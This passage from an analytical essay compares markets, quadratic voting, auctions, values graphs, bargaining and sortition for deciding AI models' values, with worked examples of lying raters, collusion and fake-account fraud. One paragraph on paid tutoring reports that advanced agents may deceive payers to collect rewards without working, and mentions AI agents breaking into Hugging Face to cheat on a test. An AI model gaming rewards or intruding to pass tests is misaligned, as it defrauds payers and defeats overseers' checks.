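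Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed equal budgets for AI agents, also propose a mission economy, in which agents would earn virtual currency for contributing to a democratically chosen mission, such as reducing plastic pollution. Smart contracts, programs that release a payment when a condition is met, could check the results and pay the agents. If one agent used the work of three others, they would receive some of the credit. The paper gives no formula for dividing it, and Deep Funding's jurors found a similar task hard even for software they knew.

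The researchers think that agents may be easier to coordinate than people, and easier to align with a clear mission than with human values in general. They acknowledge that mission-driven policies have so far disappointed in many areas. Critics say that such policies oversimplify problems, give too much power to central government and favour chosen industries. Progress on one goal can also set back another, as when environmental policies hold back growth in poorer countries. To avoid favouring particular industries, the researchers recommend paying for outcomes and leaving the method open. This approach depends heavily on how the organisers measure the outcome, which neither proposal works out.

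### Gaming a paid measure

Suppose a city pays $100 for every child who passes a reading test after using an AI tutor. Company X teaches 100 struggling readers and raises the number who pass from 20 to 50. Company Y recruits 100 strong readers and raises the number from 90 to 92. X earns $5,000 and Y earns $9,200, although X helped 30 more children pass and Y helped only 2.

The city could pay for improvement instead. It could use a lottery to decide which children get a tutor first, compare their results with those of the children still waiting, and pay $300 for each extra pass. X would then earn about $9,000 and Y about $600. But both companies could still concentrate on children just below the pass mark, or drill everyone on likely questions. A different test some months later would reveal some of the drilling, but the companies would have to wait for their money.

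AI agents have ways to cheat that a human tutor wouldn't. Tomašev and colleagues warn that advanced agents may deceive whoever pays them, collecting rewards without doing the work. *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People* (Rosenstein, 2026) mentions AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Automatic payment makes this worse, because an agent might collect thousands of rewards before anybody checks its work. The organisers could change the payments quickly once they noticed, but a citizens' assembly needs weeks to agree on a policy.

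Rosenstein, who founded One Project, helped create Facebook's like button. He hoped it would connect friends, but holding people's attention was more profitable, and the button became a way to keep them scrolling. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stop showing minors their number of likes, as part of a $17 billion settlement over social media addiction. Rosenstein concludes that the public should decide what the economy rewards. That would help when companies pursue the wrong goal, but tying money to a measure can also make it less reliable. A like was a reasonable sign of a friend's approval until money depended on it, and a reading test chosen by an assembly would come under the same pressure.

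Nobody has yet tried either proposal on AI. One Project points out that government purchasing helped build the internet, GPS and renewable energy, which is good evidence that a large public customer can steer a technology. It is much weaker evidence that citizens' assemblies can do the steering, since they didn't set the goals of those programmes. Public rewards also don't remove private demand. A company could win the city's tutoring contract and still sell Greg the address, so One Project asks for binding rules as well as rewards.

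## The case that values should not be bought or bid for

One Project would let companies compete to deliver public goals, but it wants citizens' assemblies to choose the goals. Other critics have also argued that this choice should stay out of the market, though some of their arguments are much better than others. Researchers have tested two alternatives on a small scale.

### Judging which values are wiser

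*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) dismisses markets in a single paragraph. It argues that markets usually match two actors at a time and that bargaining requires people to tell each other which trade-offs they would accept, so neither can produce the broad coordination that powerful AI needs.

This objection fits two AI assistants haggling over a holiday booking. It doesn't fit a Fisher market, where everyone's demand helps set the same prices, or a Lindahl equilibrium, where everyone has to choose the same outcome. Hayek argued that prices spare people from having to learn about each other's trade-offs. So the objection counts against only a few market designs.

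Their better argument is against voting. People's values change as they meet new situations and notice things they had missed, and a vote or an average cuts off this learning. A market has the same fault, because it uses whatever preferences people have on the day they bid.

Their alternative is closer to Wikipedia, where many people build one shared object. A chatbot asks each participant what ChatGPT should consider when it answers a divisive question, such as how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. If someone replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about real choices they have made and what they paid attention to. It turns the answers into a short "values card". Under one card, "Inspiring Discipline", ChatGPT should look for role models and strategies, and under another, "Igniting Curiosity", it should look for signs of real interest.

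GPT-4 then writes a story about somebody who moves from one value to another. In this case, a parent realises that discipline was always a means to a sense of achievement, and that curiosity can be a better means. Participants say whether the person became wiser. If most say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. Each arrow applies only in a stated context, so the resulting graph shows which values people judge wiser in each context. To find the winning value in each one, the researchers use PageRank, a method invented for ranking web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then A's win over B also raises D's score.

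The trial involved 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. They chose among three questions, on abortion, parenting and the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol in January 2021. Half of them finished within 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was in a fair position. Two comparison groups of 300 people used Pol.is, a website where people submit statements and vote on each other's, and gave lower ratings on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy.

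High ratings are not very surprising for a process in which a chatbot listens to people and writes down what they care about. An appendix also gives the 89% as the share of people who endorsed the winning value over their own. That is a much stronger claim than saying they thought their own value's position was fair.

The arrows are also open to doubt because GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could test this by having GPT-4 write a story in the opposite direction for each pair. If most people approved of that story as well, the arrow would be weak evidence that one value is wiser than the other.

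Sixty participants told the chatbot that they had had or considered an abortion. Their most common value, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This suggests that the graph can capture knowledge from experience that a vote would dilute, but the evidence is one value on one question, and only 22% of the sixty had expressed it.

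The trial did not train a model on the graph, so it did not show how such a model would behave. The method also cannot resolve cycles, which the researchers expect when one side can win only if the other loses. They suggest settling those cases by a vote or with separate personalised models. Personal prices and quadratic voting were designed for such cases, so the graph might work better as a first step before a market than as a replacement for one.

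### What a price leaves out

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a preference only ranks two options, and that people form it from reasons and from values such as honesty or health. Bids record the ranking, and perhaps its strength, but not the reasons behind it.

Suppose a company has to decide whether its chatbot may imitate users' dead relatives. Ruth wants a ban, and Sam, a widower, wants it allowed. A market would measure how much each would give up to win, but it would not reveal Ruth's reason for objecting, which is that the dead never agreed to be imitated. A company that knew her reason could allow the chatbot to imitate only people who had given written consent while alive, which might suit both Ruth and Sam. But if the market offers only a ban and unrestricted imitation, neither can bid for that option.

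A market's organiser could reply that this calls for a better list of options, and that people can discuss their reasons before the bidding starts. That seems right, but then much of the decision is made in the discussion. The reply also helps less with the pairwise market designed by Garg and colleagues, which works poorly when there is a third option that both sides quite like.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone might be unable to say which is better, even if staying came with an extra $1,000. If they found the two options equally good, that bonus would settle the choice.

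The standard economic argument that such a person is irrational is that she can be exploited. Suppose she can stay and have the $1,000. She doesn't think moving is worse, so she might swap. She doesn't think staying without the money is worse than moving, so she might swap again, and she has now lost $1,000 for nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that she can follow a simple rule of never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She gave up staying with the money, so she refuses to stay without it, and nobody can exploit her. Gaps in her preferences are therefore not a mistake that a market should correct.

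A market produces a comparison between values even when people can't make one themselves. Someone who can't weigh telling a dying patient the truth against leaving the patient some hope might split 100 credits evenly between rules that protect each. The organiser would read this as a judgement that the two matter equally, and would set prices accordingly.

The best reply is that the chatbot has to say something to the patient, and whatever it says favours one value over the other to some degree. A developer who refuses to set a price still makes that trade-off, but less openly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that people are usually willing to trade values off within a narrow context, and that decentralised markets can sometimes be exponentially more efficient than central planning. This leaves plenty of room for markets in computing time and priority slots.

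### When someone refuses any price

Suppose Ruth feels more strongly than this, and thinks that imitating the dead without their consent is so wrong that no payment could make up for it. Nine other users want the company to allow it. Each mechanism treats her refusal differently, and the outcome depends heavily on whether she offers everything she has or declines to take part in a sale she finds offensive.

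| Mechanism | Ruth offers everything she has | Ruth won't take part |
|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets for separate goods | The rule isn't for sale | The same |
| Personal prices, 100 credits each, nothing else for sale | 10% chance of a ban | No chance |
| Quadratic voting, 100 credits each | 10 votes, enough only if the other nine cast fewer than 10 in total | She loses |
| VCG auction in which the nine value permission at $20 each | She wins if she can bid more than $180, and pays $180 | She loses |
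| Market that predicts a jury | The jury decides, whatever she bets | The same |
| Competition between providers | She can switch, but others can still use the feature | The same |

Personal prices treat her best in one respect, because this market maximises Nash welfare, which is zero if anyone's utility is zero, and so never leaves a participant with no chance. If the nine had other rules they would rather spend their credits on, she could get much more than 10%. But, as with the Pell Grant, the market has no way to record that she would refuse any price. Staying away on principle never helps her. Where bids or votes decide the result, she loses whatever influence she would have had, because her bids or votes count as zero.

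Another problem with the auction is that its result depends on who has to pay whom, even when Ruth's values stay the same. If she has only $50 to spare, the most she can bid for a ban is $50. But if the ban were already in force and the nine had to buy her agreement to lift it, no sum would persuade her, and the ban would stay.

Ruth's conviction doesn't justify giving her a veto, because Sam might believe just as firmly that nobody may stand between him and his wife's memory. If both refuse any price, every procedure has to override one of them unless someone finds an option that satisfies both. A general veto right would also reward people for claiming to have absolute convictions. A more modest conclusion is that a developer should decide in advance which rules are not for sale, and can't use a market to make that decision.

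Non-market methods don't necessarily handle refusals any better. In the values graph trial, one participant first wrote that abortion was murder and that the girl in the question should not have one. The chatbot asked about her life and produced a card under which ChatGPT would help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that this must not apply to Muslims or Buddhists, because encouraging a false religion would violate her own. The chatbot answered that the card concerned only its interactions with her, and she accepted it on the condition that it covered only fellow Christians. Her value then entered the shared graph, in a branch where the winning card would have ChatGPT consider each person's own relationship with their faith. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as a success at getting beneath ideology. But her objection was about what the AI would tell other people,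 and the chatbot overcame it by telling her that they weren't affected.

### Equal credits and the sale of influence

Many people think political influence should not be for sale. The most obvious reason is that the rich would buy more of it, as they could in an auction for real money. This objection does not apply if everyone gets the same number of credits and nobody can buy, sell or give them away.

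Wealth can't be the whole objection, though. Voters have one vote each, yet most countries forbid them to sell it, even to a buyer who is no richer than they are. One worry is that a buyer could collect a great many votes, but credits that people can't transfer prevent this as well. Such credits still let people trade across issues, giving up influence over one rule for more influence over another. Legislators do this all the time when they support each other's bills, and although people complain about it, few want to make it a crime.

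Equal credits can still be unfair to people who have more to defend. Suppose a ballot contains five rules, each of which would let a chatbot mock the same minority in a different way. The minority has 100 members. Each rule has 50 supporters who care about nothing else, and nobody else votes. Under ordinary voting, the minority wins every time by 100 to 50. To oppose all five rules in a quadratic vote, each member has to split 100 credits among them, which gives about 4.5 votes on each, while each supporter casts 10 votes on a single rule. The minority loses all five by 500 to 447. A defender of quadratic voting could point out that 250 people each wanted one of these rules and only 100 opposed them. But the minority didn't choose to be the target of all five, just as the blind user in an equal-budget market didn't choose to need image descriptions.

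The objection that holds up best is that spending more credits than other people does not justify the outcome to them, even if everyone had the same budget. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, draws on a tradition in political theory that treats people as free and equal and asks which principles they might reasonably agree on despite holding different values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to be able to justify an AI's standards to each person affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. For instance, they would let copyright holders veto a model that writes out protected stories, even if most users would enjoy it.

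Most people accept elections, even though "the other side had more votes" isn't a reason either. They may do so partly because both sides first had to make their case in a public campaign. A market could also follow a debate, as the Inclusive.AI vote followed a group chat. But a market can run without anyone giving reasons, while an assembly can't reach a decision without them, so an organiser in a hurry would be tempted to leave the debate out.

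Markets also have to be compared with what developers do now. According to MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), a summary from a philosophy research group, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and written constitutions all lack political legitimacy when reasonable people disagree about morality. If they are right, lacking legitimacy would not make a market worse than current practice.

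### Bargaining from a fallback

Philosophers have also proposed negotiated compromise. In *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, Lloyd (2024) argues that when people disagree morally, an AI should follow the result of a bargain, and that two other methods can miss an attractive compromise. The first is a "moral parliament", real or simulated, whose members represent people's moral views and vote on what the AI should do. The second scores each option by how good it is according to each view, weights the scores by how widely each view is held, and picks the option with the highest total.

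Ruth and Sam can show how this happens. Suppose Ruth is, after all, willing to put numbers on the options:

| Rule | Ruth | Sam | Ruth's gain over a coin toss | Sam's gain over a coin toss | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 10 | 0 | 5 | −5 | Sam refuses |
| Written consent from the dead person | 7 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Permission from the family | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Free imitation | 0 | 10 | −5 | 5 | Ruth refuses |

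If 60 people agree with Ruth and 40 with Sam, and they all vote for their favourite, the ban wins and the 40 get nothing. Adding one Ruth's scores to one Sam's favours the compromise, written consent, with a total of 15. But if the stakes were ten times higher under Ruth's moral view, the ban would score 100 and written consent only 78.

A simulation supports the criticism of some voting rules, but not of voting in general. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), two moral theories voted on what an AI agent should do in a version of the trolley problem that included a compromise option. Under a rule called Nash voting (unrelated to Nash welfare), whichever theory had even a slight advantage determined the outcome, and the agent almost never chose the compromise. Under another rule, variance voting, the agent chose the compromise whenever the two theories had similar weight.

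The best-known rule for bargaining is the Nash bargaining solution. As *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains, it starts from a disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. It then picks the outcome with the largest product of gains over that point:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ is the first side's utility from the agreement and d₁ is its utility if there is none. Suppose the company tosses a coin between a ban and free imitation if Ruth and Sam can't agree. The fallback is then worth 5 to each. Written consent has a product of 6 and family permission has 4, so written consent wins, although both rules have the same total. As with Nash welfare, multiplying all of Ruth's numbers by ten wouldn't change the result. Nash proved that this is the only solution that never picks an outcome when another is better for both sides, treats the sides symmetrically,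 ignores the scale each side uses, and doesn't change when someone removes a losing option. Other solutions give up one of these properties for a different one, so someone still has to choose which solution to use.

The fallback, which takes effect if the talks fail, matters even more than the choice of solution. If it is a ban, Ruth already has 10 and will turn down anything else, and Sam will do the same if it is free imitation. Both have a reason to agree only if the fallback is the coin toss. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) treats the fallback as a minor assumption because people can score it like any other option, but scoring it doesn't settle who chooses it. For a chatbot, the natural fallback is whatever the company would do anyway, which gives a great deal of power to the company and to everyone who likes its current rules.

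Bargaining and markets are closer than this contrast suggests. The pairwise market also maximises a product, and amounts to a bargain in which everybody loses on every issue if they fail to agree. Lloyd's earlier working paper on moral uncertainty also uses a market, in which each moral view gets a share of a person's resources and the views trade. Its appendix covers an asymmetric version of the Nash solution, in which some sides count for more, much as they would with larger budgets.

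In a market with budgets, the organiser lists what is for sale, whereas negotiators can come up with new options. If only a ban and free imitation were on offer, Ruth and Sam would each buy a 50% chance of their preferred option, worth 5 to each, which is no better than the coin toss. By negotiating, they could come up with written consent, which is worth 7 to one and 8 to the other. But either of them can walk away from a negotiation, which nobody can do in a market. Klingefjord and colleagues' complaint is justified here, because a million people can respond to a price but can't all negotiate together.

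One way round this is to simulate the negotiation. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a language model to list everyone involved, generate possible solutions, work out what they would agree on as rational people seeking mutual benefit, and treat the result as the moral answer. This takes little effort, and a model might well suggest written consent. But the model would make up Ruth's position, and she couldn't correct it. A model instructed to look for mutual benefit may also not readily account for somebody who won't bargain.

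Bargaining also does not solve the problem of refusal. Assigning a value of 5 to a coin toss assumes that Ruth would accept some risk of free imitation. If she finds any risk intolerable, no finite numbers can represent her preferences, and the formula fails in the same way as the auction.

### A panel drawn by lot

Citizens' assemblies avoid prices by choosing a small group that resembles the public. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied this selection method to the people whose judgements train a model. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which raters from many countries scored chatbots' answers and gave details about themselves.

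Assemblies usually choose their members by sortition, a lottery with quotas. The researchers set quotas for seven characteristics, including age, religion and education, to match American adults. Many panels of 145 raters would meet these quotas, so the researchers chose among them with a lottery that makes the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. They drew one panel and trained a model only on its members' comparisons. They trained another model on everyone's comparisons, weighting each rater by their chance of selection, and proved that its training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery might draw.

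The researchers started with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model trained only to predict text. To test the results, they had GPT-5.2 write 40 questions for each of the 75 rules in a constitution that about 1,000 Americans had helped write. For each question, GPT-5.2 then ranked the five models' answers five times. The table shows how many of the other four models each model beat on average. The last column follows from the dataset sizes, since every trained model got the same number of updates.

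| Model trained on | Raters | Comparisons | Rivals beaten (out of 4) | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | – | – | 1.49 | – |
| All raters | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 | 2 |
| All raters, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 | About 2 |
| PRISM's own representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 | About 12 |
| The panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 | About 20 |

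In direct comparisons, the panel's model beat the model trained on all raters 61.8% of the time, and the weighted model did so 52.0% of the time. The order was the same for smaller Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the weighted model's advantage grew with model size.

Sana and colleagues conclude that a more representative set of raters produces a model closer to the public's values. Repetition could also explain the result, because the models that saw the same data more often did better, and repetition changes a model whoever the raters are. The researchers noticed that the models trained on the two smallest datasets had changed more, so they retrained them with fewer updates. The models' ranking stayed the same, but those two still went through their data roughly 7 to 13 times. The theorem makes representativeness a less plausible explanation, because the weighted model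 is trained toward the average panel's objective yet gained only 2 percentage points over an even contest, while the panel's model gained almost 12. Either this panel was a lucky draw or something other than representativeness helped its model. Training a model on 145 raters picked at random would help settle the question, but none of the five models was trained this way.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest, since only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States. An AI both wrote the questions and judged the answers, so the study shows which model GPT-5.2 rated as following the constitution best, not which one Americans would prefer.

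As an alternative to markets, this panel lacks what the critics value most, because its members never met, heard an argument or gave a reason. They rated answers alone, as RLHF raters always do, and the developer still needed a rule for combining their ratings. A representative panel could just as well divide credits among rules, so sortition determines who takes part but not whether they should vote, bargain or bid.

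None of these studies compared a market with a panel on the same question. Klingefjord and colleagues compared their graph with Pol.is, Sana and colleagues compared groups of raters, and the trials of quadratic voting compared it with other ways of voting. A direct test would randomly split one representative sample and give both halves the same disputed rules. One half would spend credits on the rules, and the other would hear evidence and deliberate. The researchers would then train a model on each result. Scoring the models by total benefit would favour the market, while scoring them by whether people could defend the rules would favour the panel. The fairest method would probably be to let users from outside the sample try both models, without knowing which was which, and say which rules they could live with.

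## Dishonest bids, fake accounts and unequal agents

People in an experiment mostly answer honestly because they have little to gain from lying. A vote that actually set the rules of a popular chatbot would also attract companies and campaigners with a lot to gain, and some of them would try to manipulate it. Supporters of markets think careful design can control most of this manipulation. Critics doubt that a rule that is fair in theory stays fair once people try to exploit it.

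### A rater who lies

Raters in RLHF already have a reason to lie, and *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a small example. In a chatbot version of it, each possible answer has a score for frankness and a score for caution. Rater 1 cares only about frankness and Rater 2 only about caution. The developer picks the answer with the highest total value to the two of them:

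| | Balanced answer (frankness 1/2, caution 1/2) | Frank answer (frankness 3/4, caution 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rater 2, weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Honest total | 1 | 3/4 |
| Rater 1 pretending to dislike caution, weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total with the lie | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The balanced answer wins if both raters are honest. If Rater 1 pretends to dislike caution, the frank answer wins instead, and Rater 1 gains 1/4 while Rater 2 loses 1/2.

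Training for the benefit of the worst-off rater doesn't prevent this. If Rater 2 gave each quality a weight of 1/2, the balanced answer would be worth 1/2 to each rater, and the frank one 3/4 to Rater 1 and 3/8 to Rater 2. With honest reports, the developer would choose the balanced answer, because the worst-off rater gets 1/2 rather than 3/8. But if Rater 1 tells the same lie, the balanced answer appears to be worth nothing to them, so the developer chooses the frank one and Rater 1 again gains 1/4.

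The damage can be much larger than the liar's gain. In another of the paper's examples, one answer is very good for everyone except a single rater. That rater falsely claims to care strongly about a feature that nobody values, which leads to the selection of a different answer that benefits the rater slightly and no one else.

If the developer can't charge for influence, preventing such lies completely can lose much of the value raters could have received. The paper proves that with k raters, any strategyproof method delivers, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best achievable total value, however much data the developer collects. The proof treats raters as voters and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to random rules. For example, ten raters might each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and share a second choice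 worth 0.9 to each. Choosing the shared answer gives a total of 9. Picking a rater at random and using their favourite is strategyproof but gives a total of only about 1.

The paper's remedy leaves a small incentive to lie. From each rater's comparisons, the developer estimates the weight that rater puts on each feature, then trains the model on the median weights. If three raters put weights of −1, 1 and 2 on caution, the median is 1. The third rater could claim 200 and the median would still be 1, whereas the average would jump from 0.67 to about 67. Honesty is only approximately the best strategy because the developer estimates the weights from a limited number of comparisons. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of that number.

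This guarantee holds only if the developer can set each feature to any level without affecting the others. The two answers in the example break that condition, since more frankness comes with less caution. Real models probably break it often, for the reason the Stanford chapter gave about helpfulness and harm.

A median also resists exaggeration only because it ignores how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant example, four well-off students give mentioning the grant a weight of −1, and a fifth, who needs it, gives it 20. The median is −1, so the chatbot drops the grant. The paper argues that the median approaches the average as the number of raters grows, but that is wrong for a lopsided group. With 4,000 well-off students and 1,000 who need the grant, the median is still −1 and the average is 3.2.

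The median method is supported only by theorems. The charges that Sun and colleagues designed for RLHF have at least worked on simulated groups, and they do account for how strongly people feel.

### Why an honest market for two is a dictatorship

Lying can also benefit participants in a market with credits. Dev and Ella disagree about two rules. Dev values winning the first at 90 and the second at 10, and Ella's values are the reverse. In the pairwise market, with 100 credits each, each buys the rule they care about more and gets a value of 90.

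Now Dev claims to value the first rule at 30 and the second at 70. Both agents appear to want the second rule badly, so its price rises to 140 credits and the price of the first falls to 60. Dev buys the first rule outright and spends the other 40 credits on a 29% chance of winning the second. By Dev's true values, this result is worth 92.9, while Ella's drops from 90 to 64.3.

No other way of setting prices would solve this for two people. Schummer's *Strategy-proofness versus efficiency on restricted domains* considers two people dividing a set of goods, each of whom values a bundle at the sum of its parts. It proves that any method of dividing the goods that never wastes anything and never rewards a lie is a dictatorship. Garg and colleagues describe this result, for divisible goods, as one person getting everything. The result also applies to shared decisions, because two people who disagree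 about every rule are dividing the probability of winning each one. Schummer's *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency for Small Domains of Preferences over Public Goods* (1999) finds the same conflict between avoiding waste and not rewarding lies when two people produce one shared good from a private good.

A rule can avoid dictatorship if it allows some waste. Tossing a coin for each of Dev and Ella's rules gives nobody a reason to lie, but they get an average of 50 each instead of 90. VCG payments also leave some waste because the money goes to someone outside the group, and returning it to the group can restore the incentive to lie.

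With three or more people, economists have found a rule that is efficient and strategyproof and has no fixed dictator. But under that rule, the preferences of one person, who never gets anything, determine which of the others gets everything. *Strategy-proofness and Pareto-efficiency in quasi-linear exchange economies* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2014) proves that in one setting where utility is measured in money, efficient and strategyproof rules must be dictatorial for any number of people. The result also requires that nobody can change what others get without changing their own share, and that the rule meets a mild continuity condition.

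A large group probably offers more protection in practice than these theorems suggest. If there were 500 people like Dev and 500 like Ella, one person on Dev's side telling the same lie would change nothing. But if all 500 told it, everyone on Ella's side would lose as much as she did. The same could happen if the organiser treated like-minded people as one large buyer to keep the number of permits manageable.

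### When bidders act together

VCG payments take away one person's reason to lie, but they don't stop two people from lying together. In the earlier auction, A gains 5 from policy X, while B gains 3 and C gains 1 from policy Y. With honest bids, X wins 5 to 4 and A pays 4.

If B and C agree to bid 6 each, Y wins by 12 to 5. Each owes only the loss that their participation causes. If either one were absent, Y would still win by 6 to 5, so neither pays anything. A loses 5 while B and C gain 4 between them, and the developer collects no money.

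The pact is also stable. If B expects C to bid 6, B gains nothing by going back to an honest bid, and the same is true for C. But either could misjudge the other. If B is wrong and C bids honestly, B has to pay 4 for something worth 3.

Having many participants doesn't help much here. In the example where 600 people value frank answers at 1 dollar each and 400 people value guarded ones at 1 dollar each, two of the 400 could claim 203 dollars each. Guarded answers would then win by 804 to 600, and would still win by a dollar if either one of the two dropped out, so both would pay nothing. With a limit of 10 dollars per bid, it would take 24 people to win for free this way. But the limit would also prevent anyone who honestly had more than 10 dollars at stake from bidding the full amount.

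Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) call VCG "fragile to collusion" in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. They note that variants of it have succeeded in laboratory experiments, though other economists have concluded that it is generally impractical.

### One person, many accounts

B doesn't need C's help if B can open a second account. Bidding 6 from each account wins the auction for nothing.

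Quadratic voting is vulnerable for a different reason. Ten votes cost one person 100 credits, but ten accounts that cast one vote each pay only 10 credits in total. (Ten friends can do the same by voting for one another's favourite rules.) The advantage is even bigger if the organiser gives every new account its own free credits:

| Scheme | With one account | With ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 1 vote | 10 votes |
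| Quadratic voting, 100 credits bought with money | 10 votes | About 32 votes for the same money |
| Quadratic voting, 100 free credits per account, one rule | 10 votes | 100 votes |
| Equal-budget market | 100 credits | 1,000 credits |
| VCG auction | Pays for the harm to others | Can win and pay nothing |

Ordinary elections have this weakness too, so it is hardly specific to markets. Still, giving every account the same budget treats people equally only to the extent that the list of account holders is accurate.

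### Quadratic funding

The best evidence on this problem comes from charitable giving. Quadratic funding, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl designed, applies the logic of quadratic voting to donations. People donate to the projects they like, and a sponsor tops up each project until its funding reaches:

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

Here c₁ is the first person's donation, c₂ the second's, and so on. If 100 people give a dollar each, the project gets 10,000 dollars, but if one person gives 100 dollars, it gets only 100. The formula favours many small donors because each of them would otherwise be tempted to let the others pay. Buterin and colleagues proved that the formula gives every project the amount that maximises total benefit, provided that donors are selfish, act independently and ignore the cost of the subsidy.

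A fraudster can profit from quadratic funding by posing as many donors. In one example from Buterin and colleagues, the sponsor scales the quadratic amount down to a tenth. Someone who poses as 20 people and gives a dollar as each of them pays 20 dollars, and the cause, which could be their own bank account, receives 40. Buterin and colleagues put the break-even point at ten accounts. But their full formula also passes on 90% of the direct donations, so even two accounts are profitable, turning 2 dollars into 2.20.

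Exploiting the formula is harder for a group of real people than for one person running 100 accounts, because group members can cheat each other. If 100 members of a cartel each contribute 1,000 dollars, the scaled-down formula pays out 1 million dollars, and each member makes a profit of 9,000 dollars. A member who secretly contributes nothing still gets a share of 9,801 dollars, which is 801 dollars more than the profit from contributing. Unless the cartel can monitor everyone's payments, it will probably fall apart.

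Donors can also skew the results without cheating. Miller, Weyl and Kanich proved in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) that quadratic funding overpays whenever any donor cares about someone else's benefit as well as their own. When the sponsor's pool is fixed, the extra money comes from other projects. In their example, one project helps two people and another helps one person, who has many friends who donate out of kindness. With enough friends, nearly the whole pool goes to the second project.

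The researchers interviewed eight volunteers who manage funding rounds on Gitcoin, which has used quadratic funding since 2018. Six said quadratic funding rewarded the most popular projects too much, and several called it a popularity contest.

### Discounting support from connected people

Miller and colleagues designed a correction for Gitcoin. The ordinary formula adds a subsidy for every pair of donors. The corrected one adds a subsidy for every pair of groups, and counts only donors who belong to one of the two groups and not the other. At Gitcoin, a donor's groups are the projects they have given to, and someone who splits their money equally between two projects counts half in each. The table works out three simple cases, before the organisers scale the amounts to fit the pool:

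| Two donors each give $1 to a project, and… | Ordinary subsidy | Corrected subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| neither gives to anything else | $2 | $0 |
| both also give $1 to the same second project | $2 | $0 |
| each also gives $1 to a different second project | $2 | $1 |

Ten fake accounts that give only to the fraudster's project therefore attract no subsidy. A more careful fraudster could have each account also give a dollar to a second project, different for each account. The main project would attract 45 dollars before scaling, half of what the ordinary formula would add, and the fraudster would have spent twice as much. So the correction makes this fraud less profitable but doesn't rule it out.

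An earlier way of grouping donors did much worse. It grouped people only if they had given to exactly the same projects, so a tiny donation to an unusual project was enough to make an account look unconnected. The team abandoned it for that reason.

Round managers could choose the ordinary formula, the correction or a blend of the two. From late 2023, Gitcoin ran 38 rounds that gave away about $4.5 million. Managers used the correction or a blend in 32 of the rounds (84%), which gave away about $4 million. The paper's headline figure of 89% adoption matches the share of the money. All eight interviewees thought the correction distributed money better than the ordinary formula. Half worried that it gave people less reason to take part, since a donation no longer always attracts a subsidy.

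Unlike most of the schemes for AI, the correction has been deployed, but the deployment shows what managers preferred, not whether the money did more good. Gitcoin also uses other tools against fake accounts, so the correction's effect on fraud is unclear. One of the researchers worked part-time at Gitcoin during the design. The researchers also ran a simulation with 25 invented donors in five groups, in which the correction did at least as well as the ordinary formula no matter how much the donors cared about one another.

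Miller and colleagues explain how to apply the same discount to quadratic voting, but this is only a proposal so far. The discount could easily backfire in a vote on a chatbot's rules. If blind users who know each other through an association all voted for better image descriptions, the formula would treat them like a clique of friends, even though they are connected because they share a need. One of the interviewees made a similar complaint about Gitcoin, where people who independently reach the same view about which projects deliver can lose influence for agreeing.

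### Checking identity without exposing voters

Buterin and colleagues think identity checks are essential, and that without some control over fraud, quadratic funding "simply cannot get off the ground". They would also audit small groups that receive a lot of money, and fine cheats far more than they stole. They tested none of these remedies.

Identity checks can put voters at risk when the subject is sensitive. A developer that checked passports before a vote on what a chatbot may say about abortion could end up with a list of voters' names and opinions, and a leak might endanger some of them. The people most afraid of a leak would be the most likely to stay away, and they may also be the people the outcome affects most. A record of who voted for what would also make bribery easier, because a buyer could check that the seller had voted as agreed.

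Elections check voters' identities and keep the ballot secret. An online system could do both if one organisation confirmed that each person is real and issued them a single anonymous pass, and another counted the votes without seeing names. This seems better than open sign-up or named votes, though it would exclude people without documents, and voters would have to trust the two organisations not to compare records.

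Discounting connected people also conflicts with privacy, because the organiser has to know who is connected to whom. Gitcoin first looked for its donors' groups in public blockchain records of events and memberships, but only about 20% of donors had any such records. It then used their donations instead, which it already had on record. An AI developer would have to learn about its users' friends, political parties or religions, or infer them from earlier votes, and many users would object to that more than to showing a passport once.

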